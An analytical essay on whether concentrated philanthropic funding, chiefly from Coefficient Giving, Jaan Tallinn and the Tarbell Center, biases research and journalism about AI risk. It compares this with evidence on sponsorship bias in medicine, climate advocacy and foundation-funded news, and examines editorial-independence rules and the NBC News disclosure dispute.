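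If Williams is right, more diverse funding would not solve the problem, because the people who run these organisations would still want an outcome that most of the public rejects. But a person can favour eventually handing control to AI systems that have proved trustworthy, and still want to stop today's companies from building systems that nobody can control. The share of people who hold this belief is therefore weak evidence of how many of them would oppose a halt now.

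Williams believes that the danger is real but doubts that people with friends and fortunes at AI companies will do what is necessary to prevent it. A common defence of the field does not quite address this doubt. A month earlier, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argued against the idea that warnings about AI are a trick to raise companies' share prices or get rid of competitors. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. He also argued that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence that company money did not create the concern.

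The best reply to Williams is that organisations with these ties have repeatedly criticised Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, most of whose recorded grants came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, led its newsletter with accusations of recklessness against Anthropic five days after the listing. It also pays for the site that published Williams's essay. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served as a recommender for Tallinn's grants, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also called the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. The pseudonymous writer CA23 went further on LessWrong. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) accused the company of racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control,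 and advised its employees on what to do about it.

A donor may welcome criticism of a company but refuse to fund a campaign to close it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a better test of whether donors will fund work that conflicts with their financial interests, because its leaders want an international ban on developing superintelligence. Such a ban would destroy much of Anthropic's value and could cost Tallinn, one of the field's main donors, a great deal of money. He nevertheless gave the institute about $1.6 million in 2025.

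On present evidence, Williams's argument fits Coefficient Giving better than it fits Tallinn. Coefficient Giving last made a large grant to the institute in 2020, and some people in the field have complained for years that it is reluctant to support anyone who wants to stop AI companies. It may have held back for other reasons, such as doubts about the institute's research or about whether a ban is achievable, and grant records can show a pattern over time but not a funder's motives.

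Anthropic's employees will be free to give away most of their shares in 2027. Some may support groups that want to halt Anthropic's work, as Tallinn has done. But many will probably give through donor-advised funds, so the public may not be able to tell which employees supported those groups.

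## How funding can alter analysis: studies from medicine, climate policy and journalism

Donors can influence what an organisation publishes without asking for changes. They can fund people who already agree with them, and those people may avoid annoying them when a grant comes up for renewal. They can also fund work on some subjects and not on others. When a few donors fund most of a field, its members may come to rely on one another for facts, reviews and jobs. Nobody has properly measured these effects among organisations that write about existential risk from AI, but researchers have looked for similar effects in medicine, climate policy and journalism.

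### How to tell influence from agreement

Selection by funders is hard to detect because nobody has to change their views, and every funded writer may correctly believe that they have always written what they think. Suppose 1,000 people want to write about AI, and 200 of them think extinction is a serious danger. A donor funds 30% of those 200 and 10% of the rest, which makes 60 worried writers and 80 unworried ones. Worried writers are 20% of the applicants but 43% of the grant recipients. If the donor then renews 90% of the worried writers' grants and 30% of the others', the worried writers' share rises to 69%.

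If donors ignored applicants' views, the funded writers would hold roughly the same range of views as all the applicants. A gap between the two groups suggests that donors selected for certain views, although they may have selected for skill and the more skilled writers may happen to be more worried. To find out whether money changed anyone's views, a researcher would have to compare what writers published before and after their first grant. If their views moved towards the donor's while those of similar applicants who got nothing did not, the money probably had an effect. Changes in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels can raise or cut a grant regardless of the work, which is close to the experiment a researcher would want, but a study would need the rejected applications as well as the successful ones.

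If editors become more cautious before a grant renewal, the timing of their articles should show it. They have most reason to soften criticism of a donor, or of companies the donor likes, in the months before the decision, so critical articles would become rarer as the date approached and more common once the money had arrived. At an outlet without this caution, the amount of criticism would depend on the news rather than the grant calendar. But a count of published articles would miss editors who are cautious all year and ideas they drop before anyone starts writing. Researchers would also need rejected pitches, early drafts and interviews with former staff.

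Funding's effect on topic choice is easier to measure. If a newsroom wins a grant for stories about AI and biological weapons, its coverage should shift towards that subject more than coverage at similar newsrooms without the grant. Every article may be accurate, so a reader who checks them one at a time won't notice the loss of the stories that the same reporters would otherwise have written.

People who share sources tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement alone proves little, since careful people with good evidence ought to agree. But if ten newsletters publish the same wrong estimate and all of them took it from one spreadsheet, they amount to one source. Statisticians can calculate how much such overlap matters. If n estimates have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

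n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten organisations count as about 1.8 independent ones, and even with a correlation of 0.2 they count as only 3.6. If they shared no sources or assumptions, the correlation would be close to zero and they would count as about ten. Shared employers make correction less likely, because the person who notices a mistake may hope to work for the people who made it.

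### Drug companies and the trials they pay for

Medicine has the best measurements of how funding alters analysis, because reports of clinical trials usually declare who paid and many trials are similar enough to compare. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s.

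The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. It brought together 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Each paper compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other backing.

| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
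|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that the outcome was 27% more common in sponsored studies. The confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, so an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference. The review therefore shows a clear association between sponsorship and favourable results and conclusions, but shows almost nothing about harms. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

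Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who is getting the treatment. They were no worse at assigning patients to groups, following them up or reporting the outcomes they had planned to report. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias has causes that standard checks of a study's methods miss. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and her colleagues suggested several possible causes to Medical Xpress, in *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), including how sponsors frame a question and the "spin" they put on their conclusions.

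In 2006 the psychiatrist Stephan Heres and his colleagues examined sponsored comparisons of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that about nine in ten favoured the sponsor's product. A more innocent explanation for favourable results is that trials are expensive, so companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. But that can't explain why, when two companies' drugs were compared, the one that came out ahead often depended on which company had paid.

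The effect is real but moderate. If 60% of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a risk ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 80% of sponsored studies did too. Even if sponsorship caused the entire difference, about three quarters of the favourable conclusions in sponsored studies would have been favourable anyway. A reader who assumed that sponsorship had changed every favourable conclusion would therefore be wrong more often than one who assumed it had changed none. It is also unclear how far sponsored studies exaggerate a treatment's benefits, because the nineteen papers that examined this reported their data too differently for the reviewers to combine them.

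*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides later evidence of the same pattern. It covers 409 trials with industry money. Of those funded by industry alone, 92% favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio of 2.9 can make this difference seem larger than it is, since favourable results were only about 15% more common. The comparison has no group entirely free of industry money, and doctors may cite successful trials more often than failures, so it can't replace the Cochrane estimate.

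### From profit to belief

The financial incentive that drives the medical results is weak in AI risk analysis, or at least has no obvious direction. A donor who fears extinction does not profit from an alarming report the way a drug company profits from a favourable trial. If the donor also owns AI shares, they might lose money from strict regulation or gain if people believe AI will soon be immensely powerful.

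Belief can still bias selection. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper with identical methods but different results. They rated the methods more highly when the results supported their own theoretical views. A grant investigator reading two proposals on AI risk may likewise sincerely judge the one that fits his own forecast to be more rigorous. Mahoney's experiment is a better guide to this kind of donor than the drug trials because his reviewers had no money at stake, though it is old and small.

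This field also has less to restrain a biased writer. The Cochrane reviewers could check a trial's conclusions against its numbers, but an essay about whether AI will escape human control consists almost entirely of conclusions. Medical opinion pieces are a closer comparison, and Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) included them in a review of 21 studies, *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*. Across all the document types, favourable recommendations were 26% more common when the writers had financial ties to the manufacturer (confidence interval 9% to 44%). For opinion pieces alone, the risk ratio was 2.62, but the interval ran from 0.91 to 7.55, so the true effect could be very large or absent.

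Results for the other types of document were uncertain too. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* points out that the interval for guidelines, 0.93 to 1.69, is consistent with no effect. It also cites an earlier review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial ties. Such ties put some conflicted writers in the "independent" group, which probably makes the measured difference too small. Nejstgaard and colleagues could not say whether non-financial conflicts, which would include a strong prior belief about AI, affected recommendations. The medical literature therefore gives a good estimate of how commercial interests affect research, but little basis for estimating the effect of strong beliefs.

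### Climate groups with and without corporate money

The climate studies are closer to the question about AI because they compare organisations that were already on the same side. Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, studied 164 American groups that cast doubt on climate change or on the need to act against it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some Americans remain skeptical about climate change*, Farrell added 73 groups to 91 from earlier work by the sociologist Robert Brulle, who had traced nearly $560 million from 140 foundations to those 91 between 2003 and 2010.

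Farrell recorded which groups had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations, two of the most influential donors. He then collected everything the groups had published about climate change from 1993 to 2013, a total of 40,785 texts, including press releases, blog articles and conference transcripts. A computer program sorted the texts into themes by which words tended to appear together. Nobody had to choose the themes in advance, so the researcher's expectations had less chance to shape the result.

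The groups with corporate money wrote more of the material meant to polarise debate, and they covered different themes. Themes that grew more dominant among them included the idea that climate change is part of a natural cycle and the benefits of carbon dioxide (World Economic Forum, 2015). Farrell reported trends in themes over time, not a single number that could be compared with the risk ratios from medicine.

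Every group in the sample was already contrarian, so donors' preference for contrarians can't by itself explain the differences between them. But ExxonMobil may have looked for groups that already liked to write about natural cycles. Corporate donors may also have preferred large, well-connected groups, which might have developed similar themes without the money. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to follow individual groups from before their first corporate grant.

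In a companion paper, Farrell (2016) mapped the ties between the same 164 organisations and 4,556 people. He also measured how closely their language resembled news coverage, presidential speeches and texts from Congress. His method turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its vocabulary, then calculates the cosine of the angle between two lists. The result is close to 1 when the texts use words in similar ways. The same method could show whether newsletters on AI risk have converged on one vocabulary. Showing who copied whom would also require accurate dates, and the method can't distinguish copying from two writers describing the same event.

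Farrell's main study would be hard to repeat for AI risk because so few of the relevant organisations have managed without money from Coefficient Giving that a comparison group would be hard to find. A researcher could instead compare an organisation's themes before and after its first large grant, since most of these organisations publish nearly everything online and grant databases record roughly when the money arrived. ExxonMobil also has products to protect, unlike most donors to work on AI risk. Farrell's results are therefore better evidence that funded groups can differ in emphasis than that a worried philanthropist's funding would produce a difference of the same size.

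The evidence is thinner in two later studies, in which researchers looked for more detail. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* describes an attempt to link particular claims by conservative think tanks to money from the ten best-connected donors. After matching the texts to the available funding records, the researchers had 14 observations, so even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance.

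*Obstructing Action* (Brulle, 2021) estimates how much organisations with many interests spend on climate. Brulle and his colleagues multiplied each organisation's annual spending by the share of its documents that were mainly about climate. If a think tank spent $10 million and 30% of its documents were mainly about climate, the estimate would be $3 million. The same method could give a rough cost for the Center for AI Safety's publications, which grant records don't separate from the rest of the charity's work. However, it would give a newsletter written in two days the same weight as a paper that took a year.

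### Newsrooms that live on foundation grants

Of the three fields, journalism has the funders most like the donors behind AI-risk analysis, since most foundations that pay for news want to improve the world and do not sell a product. Researchers have mostly studied these foundations through interviews, which can uncover pressures that don't show in published articles but can't measure how large the effects are. A review by Lincoln (2025) in the *International Journal of Communication* found limited research on philanthropy in journalism and very little on its economics.

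*Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019), the main study of international news, draws on more than 70 interviews with journalists, foundation staff and intermediaries. It found that foundations did not try to dictate what reporters wrote. But very few of the nonprofit outlets could have survived without the grants, and the money changed their work in other ways. Journalists spent time on tasks that had little to do with reporting, such as documenting the effects of their stories for funders. At small outlets, reporters did these tasks themselves and so produced less journalism.

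Foundation money also led newsrooms to do more on the themes that foundations paid for and, in some cases, less on everything else. Scott and his colleagues call this tendency "thematization", and Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Philanthropy Affects the Shape of Nonprofit Journalism* lists it among the main effects of foundation funding. But readers also gained, because some of the funded coverage was longer and further from the daily news agenda than commercial outlets would have paid for.

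For *The New Advertisers*, Ferrucci and Nelson (2019) interviewed more than 40 people at American nonprofit news sites that began online and at foundations that fund such sites. They compared foundations with the advertisers who paid for most journalism in the 20th century. Newsrooms long treated any influence by advertisers on the news as unethical, but foundations often make grants on the assumption that they will have some editorial influence. Nieman Lab (2020) explained that the grants tended to come with expectations that newsrooms would do new things, which is different from a donor asking them to drop a story. Journalists who could speak anonymously were often very sceptical of the arrangement.

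The two studies seem to conflict on whether funders influence which topics get covered, since Ferrucci and Nelson found no push towards or away from particular subjects. The type of grant may explain the difference. A foundation that pays for coverage of global health doesn't need to push a newsroom towards the subject, because the newsroom agreed to cover it when it took the grant. The outlets in the two studies also did different work. International reporting is expensive and has few commercial backers, so its funders have more say over which stories get produced.

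Both findings probably carry over to AI. A fellowship for reporters who cover AI, like those the Tarbell Center offers, fixes the subject before the reporter has written anything. Readers get more stories about AI, and may get fewer about other subjects if the fellow isn't an extra member of staff. General support should cause less distortion than a grant for one theme, though a publication devoted to AI risk has already chosen its theme. The interviews can't establish whether foundation money changes a story's conclusions. Reporters may not notice their own caution, and foundation staff have a reason to say they never interfere. Interviewers can also easily miss people who refused the money or whose outlets closed.

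Newsrooms sometimes break with a donor. Wright, Scott and Bunce (2019) studied a humanitarian news organisation that ended its relationship with a foundation connected to 1MDB, the Malaysian state investment fund at the centre of a corruption scandal. But that donor was "tainted", and its reputation could damage the journalists' own. It is harder to leave a donor whom everyone in the newsroom respects, and most people who write about AI risk seem to respect their donors.

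### What happens inside think tanks

Research on how funding affects think tanks is weaker than the equivalent research on newsrooms, partly because many think tanks don't say who funds them. In 2025 the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, examined 50 leading American foreign policy think tanks and found that 18 did not reveal their donors. Researchers can't test for donor influence at those 18, and the think tanks that do publish their donors may be the ones with the least to hide.

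Individual cases can reveal mechanisms that don't show up in statistics. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that the think tank New America had parted with a team of researchers who criticised the power of large technology companies. The team's leader, Barry Lynn, had just praised a European fine on Google. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. A year earlier, when Lynn was planning a conference critical of Google, New America's president had asked him in an email to think about how he was endangering funding for others.

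Google denied any part in the decision, and New America's president said Lynn had lost his job because he would not cooperate with colleagues. Whoever was right, the earlier email is good evidence of caution before a grant renewal. A manager who wanted a larger grant asked a researcher to consider the donor, without Google having to request it. Outsiders learned of the email only because Lynn fell out with his employer. Similar messages would stay private in organisations without such a dispute, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

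### Studies of the AI safety field itself

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give the most detailed academic account of how people in this field come to share beliefs. They argue that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have become one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read about AI risk in a university club, take career advice from people in the movement, join an AI company and then rely on the movement's forum for research. Each step makes the next more likely, and most of the people the student meets have taken the same steps.

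This is good evidence that the network exists and that people get ideas and jobs from it. It can't show that the network changed anyone's conclusions, because Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and did not study others in the same way. Climate scientists and heart surgeons also train together, read the same journals and recommend one another for jobs. A researcher would need to compare AI safety with fields like these to show that it is unusually closed, and would also need evidence about AI to show that being closed has led the field to wrong conclusions.

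Shazeda Ahmed, the study's lead author, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the study began in 2022, when she expected FTX money to strengthen an already tightly knit community. Some computer science professors used grants from the FTX Future Fund to take a semester off teaching. She said they thought of the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the funder's beliefs. Funding like this can affect the choice of topic alone, since a professor with no particular view about extinction could spend several months on a question that interested the donor.

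She also recalled asking her co-authors why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. The community instead grew after FTX collapsed. If these beliefs had depended on money alone, losing such a large donor should have weakened them. But this is a poor test, because Coefficient Giving funded some of the projects that had lost their FTX money, and ChatGPT appeared in the same month as the bankruptcy.

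The critics have a network too. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The issue's editors told Hendrix that they had wanted a more supportive process, and that earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from writing about power or criticising the field. The editors may well have been right about those reviewers, but people who already agree about an industry are less likely to notice weak points in one another's criticism of it, a complaint critics also make about AI safety forums.

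Campos and Schiff describe what may be the clearest example of a donor's outlook spreading through the field. The field's founders, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, thought making advanced AI safe would be extremely difficult and expected its abilities to jump suddenly. From about 2015, a less pessimistic group gained influence. Its members expected gradual progress and wanted to work with AI companies on practical experiments. Holden Karnofsky was one of its leaders, and Open Philanthropy, which he ran, soon became the field's main funder. Campos and Schiff write that its grants let Open Philanthropy express "its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels".

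The order of events fits selection well, but it would also fit if researchers changed their minds because AI was improving gradually, through systems they could experiment on. Campos and Schiff don't try to separate the two explanations. Someone could begin by checking what the early recipients of Open Philanthropy's grants wrote before 2015, since much of the argument took place on public forums that still exist.

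Donors have not produced uniform opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about what they expected from AI, how a catastrophe might happen and what mistakes the field had made. The experts disagreed more than outsiders might expect. However, the interviewer had asked them to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others, an instruction that makes sense only if deference is common. Their answers may therefore vary more than their published work, in which they often cite one another.

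Journalists in the field have raised the problem too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's burdens by building a separate intellectual world, but may have given up some of academia's strengths. One of these is review by people who don't share an author's assumptions. A think tank on AI risk could cheaply regain some of that outside review by paying a few sceptical economists or computer scientists to look for errors before publication, as long as it didn't choose only sceptics it already liked.

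## Editorial independence: written rules and disputed cases

Researchers who interviewed people at foundation-funded news outlets found little sign of donors dictating stories. Yet written rules on editorial independence deal mainly with that danger, and usually cover hiring, renewals and the choice of subjects less fully. Since autumn 2025, critics of AI-risk journalism have focused mostly on those less-covered areas and on whether readers knew who was paying.

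### Published rules

The Institute for Nonprofit News, a membership body for American nonprofit newsrooms, has a standard that many outlets copy into their own policies. Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn scientific papers, does so in *Our Editorial Independence Policy*. Under the standard, a newsroom keeps full authority over its content, separates decisions about coverage from all its sources of revenue, and gives no donor a right to review or influence its work. It must name everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year. It may take anonymous gifts only as general support and with safeguards on how it spends them.

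The Allbritton Journalism Institute (AJI) adopted a version for its Washington news site, NOTUS, that also allows donations for coverage of particular topics, provided the newsroom controls the coverage. A donor may therefore pay for a series on AI and biological weapons but may not read it before publication. The American Press Institute's guidance for newsrooms and funders is similar, and rules out funders reviewing coverage before publication or directing its conclusions.

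The table compares the standard with the rules and practices of four organisations that publish work on AI risk. RAND, a large American research institute, does most of its work for government agencies, but donors including Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn have helped fund its research on AI.

| Organisation | Donors' access to content | Donors it names | Ties it mentions in publications | Staff shares in AI companies |
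|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Nonprofit News standard | No review or influence | Those giving $5,000 or more a year | No rule | No rule |
| Transformer | No review or influence | Its main funder, with a link to the Tarbell Center's list | Stories about funders and interviews with their staff | Not allowed |
| Tarbell Center | No control over fellows' or grant recipients' work | Those giving more than $10,000 | Asks newsrooms to mention its support | Presumably the host newsroom's rules |
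| AI Frontiers | The funder's director is editor-in-chief | The Center for AI Safety | Contributors' jobs, in author notes | Editor-in-chief took none when he became an adviser to xAI |
| RAND | No influence on findings, though clients commission research | The funders of each report | The funders of each report | Staff must declare conflicts |

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* goes further than the benchmark on personal investments and disclosure. Staff may not own shares in companies that the site covers, bet on their prices or hold funds that specialise in AI, though they may own broad index funds. A reporter with a significant conflict, such as a spouse who works for an AI company, may not cover that company directly but may write about its competitors or the wider industry, with a disclosure in the article. Freelancers only have to tell their editor about possible conflicts,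 and the editor decides whether readers need to know.

Transformer's conflict-of-interest rules exempt friendships. This matters more in a small field, where reporters are likely to have friends among the people they write about. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, is stricter on this point and requires its own investigators to report close friends as possible conflicts.

Transformer's editors also promise to disclose the relationship when they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one. The promise doesn't cover companies a funder has invested in or other recipients of its money. Coefficient Giving supports so many researchers that a Transformer reporter could quote three of them in one article, all with the same main funder as the reporter, without having to disclose it. Disclosing every such link would soon bore readers into ignoring the notes, so the limits may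 be sensible, but readers who want to know about shared funders have to look them up.

The policy gives 8 September 2025 as the date of its last update but uses the name Coefficient Giving, which the funder adopted that November. Somebody has edited the page since, perhaps only to change the name, but readers cannot tell whether anything else changed.

AI Frontiers can't have the usual separation between publisher and editor, because its editor-in-chief, Dan Hendrycks, also directs the Center for AI Safety, the charity that funds it. Hendrycks has taken steps to limit his personal financial conflicts of interest. When he became an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023, he took a salary of one dollar and no shares. In 2024 he gave up his stake in Gray Swan, an AI security company he had co-founded, after opponents of SB 1047 accused him of standing to profit from the bill. But a contributor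 who wants to criticise the Center for AI Safety still has to submit the article to its director.

RAND's reports on AI have stated that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, and have often listed the donors. Readers see this in the report itself, and a newsletter could easily include a similar disclosure. But RAND is a contract research organisation, so its clients often choose the question, and more awkward questions can go unasked even when RAND answers honestly.

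Transformer's policy repeats the core views on AI from its About page and encourages staff to publish their own opinions. Most newsrooms leave readers to infer such views. Stating them also helps readers see how they affect who works there, since a reporter who thinks transformative AI is a fantasy is unlikely to apply.

### What a firewall leaves open

Cillian Crosson, the Tarbell Center's executive director, has described two firewalls, one between donors and the center's work and the other between the center and the newsrooms it supports (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Neither prevents the center from screening the fellowship candidates from whom editors choose. Applicants for the 2027–28 fellowship take a work test in December or January, then interview with the center, and then with newsrooms.

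The center promises on its website to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", a line quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. But when it advertised its 2025–26 fellowship to effective altruists, it described the ideal applicant as someone who wanted a career in journalism and was concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI, and it presented journalism as a neglected career for people who want to reduce those risks. A person can be concerned about AI without expecting extinction, but a good reporter who thought the risks exaggerated would reasonably have concluded that the center preferred other applicants.

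The center now describes the fellowship more neutrally, as a programme for journalists and subject experts interested in covering AI. A center employee has also written that the center often funds reporting that staff disagree with. The center could use its files on successful and rejected applicants to check whether its practice matches the newer wording.

Rules about editorial control also don't prevent a donor or manager from refusing to renew funding or a placement because of what somebody wrote. A donor who may not read a draft can still read everything an organisation publishes before deciding whether to give again, and the Tarbell Center gets 89% of its recorded donations from one donor. Fellows are in a similar position on a smaller scale, because they can extend their placements by a year only if there is money to pay them.

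The *Editorial Independence Policy* of Filter, an online magazine about drug policy, partly addresses funders' influence on the choice of subjects. Filter's publisher admits that a grant restricted to one area of coverage can affect editorial decisions, lists all such grants and labels each article they pay for. It also names anyone who gives $500 or more a year, except private individuals who insist on anonymity. If newsrooms applied the labelling rule to fellows, every article by a Tarbell fellow would carry a label, including the one that caused the dispute at NBC News.

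### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow in September 2025, about a month before it announced large layoffs. In October the fellow reported accusations that OpenAI was using subpoenas to silence nonprofits that had criticised it. One of the nonprofits was the Future of Life Institute, which had given money to the Tarbell Center.

OpenAI then complained to NBC in private. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that the company was unhappy about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. NBC responded by adding a disclosure to the published article without drawing attention to it. Tani's account appeared on Semafor on 7 December. (Its opening dates the NBC story to "last month", but Tani later calls it an October article, which is correct.)

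The Washington Examiner's critical article about the fellowship came out around the time Semafor began asking questions. It reported only that NBC had "included" a disclosure, which a reader would naturally take to mean that the disclosure had been there from the start. The two accounts are compatible, but the timing matters because a note in the original story would have shown a newsroom handling a conflict properly. NBC added the note only after the subject of the story objected, so its editors either hadn't known about the connection or hadn't thought it worth mentioning. Neither account gives the date the note appeared, so it is unclear how long the story ran without it.

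The Future of Life Institute was also one of the center's smaller institutional donors, and its $150,000 is 0.6% of the donations that Manifund records for the center. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, has given the center 14 times as much, though some of that came after the story. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in OpenAI's closest rival, which is arguably more relevant to a story about OpenAI than the institute's grant. Explaining all this would have bored NBC's audience, but NBC could have covered most of it by stating in one sentence that the Tarbell Center paid the reporter and linking to the center's donors.

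OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. People who want faster AI development, some of them allies of the company, claimed more broadly that newsrooms were accepting free labour and favouring one ideology in return. Crosson replied that the fellows and their host newsrooms had total autonomy, and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting because it could not answer the findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the funder was not involved in coverage decisions. She used to be executive editor of *TIME*, which has had four Tarbell fellows.

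People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, stressed that the fellows worked under the newsrooms' own editors. None would discuss the arrangement on the record, perhaps because they doubted it was entirely proper. An executive at one partner outlet said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

Crosson's defence doesn't fully address the complaint, because NBC's article could be accurate in every detail and still need a disclosure. NBC evidently accepted this when it added one. OpenAI didn't publicly point to any error in the story, and with its resources and strong motive, it probably would have if there had been one.

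Tani's case for caution didn't rest on any misconduct. He accepted that the fellows had produced real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But with trust in the media at a record low, he thought editors should hesitate before taking in reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view on one of the biggest stories in the world. He linked the arrangement to a general loosening of the old separation between editorial work and revenue. Semafor had itself hosted a Tarbell fellow that year and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. A leading expert on nonprofit media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

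In 2014 WNET, a public television station in New York, acted on similar reasoning when it returned a $3.5 million gift from the Arnold Foundation, whose founder had campaigned for cuts to public pensions. The gift had funded a WNET series called *Pension Peril*. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes the station as saying it wanted to remove any perception that the foundation's interests had affected the reporting, though WNET did not concede that they had. The Arnold case was more serious than NBC's because the gift paid for a series on the subject the donor was campaigning about, whereas the Future of Life Institute's grant went to an intermediary and had no connection with the subpoenas.

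Tofel (2026), the former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, takes the opposing view in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, arguing against vetting donors for their politics. He thinks a newsroom that bans some donors will be suspected of treating them unfairly in its coverage and will appear to endorse the donors it accepts. He says he would happily have taken money from the Koch family. His argument works well for money that a newsroom can spend as it likes, but less well for a fellowship, because the funder has helped to pick the reporter and the subject before the editor is involved.

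The Washington Examiner tried to show an effect on coverage by reviewing what the 2025 fellows had published. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, but it published no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat. Many of its examples had little to do with the donors' distinctive concerns. They included deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy used by data centres, all of which are at least as popular with critics who think talk of extinction is a distraction. The Examiner also acknowledged that a few of the fellows' stories covered AI's benefits and that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives any newsroom that wants readers a reason to run them, whoever pays its reporters.

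The same article mentioned The Argument, a centre-left publication that received $1 million from Coefficient Giving for journalism on economic growth and related policies. The publication later ran several articles expressing worry about AI, including a favourable review of a book that warns of human extinction. But its editors may have been worried about AI before the grant, which was for other subjects.

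### Ten million dollars for newsrooms

Before the NPR grants, the Tarbell Center had committed about $400,000 over four years, mostly to early-career journalists and individual reporting projects. It now aims to give at least $10 million to newsrooms, media ventures and series by the end of 2027, 25 times as much in about 15 months. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the first two grants are $480,000 for *Machine Gods* and $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team. *Machine Gods* is a free, twice-weekly video show presented by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton in partnership with NPR. Most later grants should be between $50,000 and $500,000, with a few in the millions. Newsrooms can apply for the current round until 11 December.

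These two grants give the center very different amounts of leverage. NPR's annual budget is around $300 million, so it could lose $250,000 without much trouble, even after Congress withdrew federal funding from public broadcasting in 2025. Losing $480,000 would be much harder for a new show with two presenters and a small production team.

Grant recipients make all their own editorial decisions, but the Tarbell Center has published a list of subjects it wants covered, including AI policy, incidents, labour markets, China, lobbying and AI's potential to transform society. Accountability reporting on the leading AI companies comes first, as it did among the six focus areas for the center's smaller grants in June (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). These are reasonable subjects, and newsrooms don't have to apply, but the list can steer coverage as any themed grant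 can.

One of the priorities would be a good test of the center's independence. Roush describes it as investigations of lobbying and campaign finance, which would include what AI safety groups and donors spent on the midterm elections. Abu-Fadel describes it as covering AI companies and political groups aligned with them, which might leave out the safety side. If the center pays for a serious investigation of its allies' political spending, that will be better evidence than any policy it could publish.

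Tani called the center "close to the AI safety movement". Crosson told him that the fund would let the center support a wider range of perspectives. Roose said Newton had already worked with the center through his newsletter, Platformer, and that the center had not interfered in editorial decisions. This account is useful because it comes from someone with experience of the arrangement, but he had just accepted nearly half a million dollars.

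Newton has other connections with the center. Platformer has hosted Tarbell fellows, and Creative Writing News listed him on the panel of journalists that judges applications for the center's individual reporting grants. The first large grant thus went to someone the center knew well, as grants in this field often do, although Newton would have been an obvious candidate anyway because he and Roose already presented one of the best-known technology podcasts.

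On that earlier podcast, *Hard Fork*, Newton told listeners that his partner worked at Anthropic. At Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes, such a relationship would probably bar a reporter from covering Anthropic directly. Newton relies on disclosure instead, which many journalists consider enough. The center can't easily require its recipients to follow the stricter rule, because its promise not to interfere in their news coverage prevents it from imposing good practices as well as bad ones.

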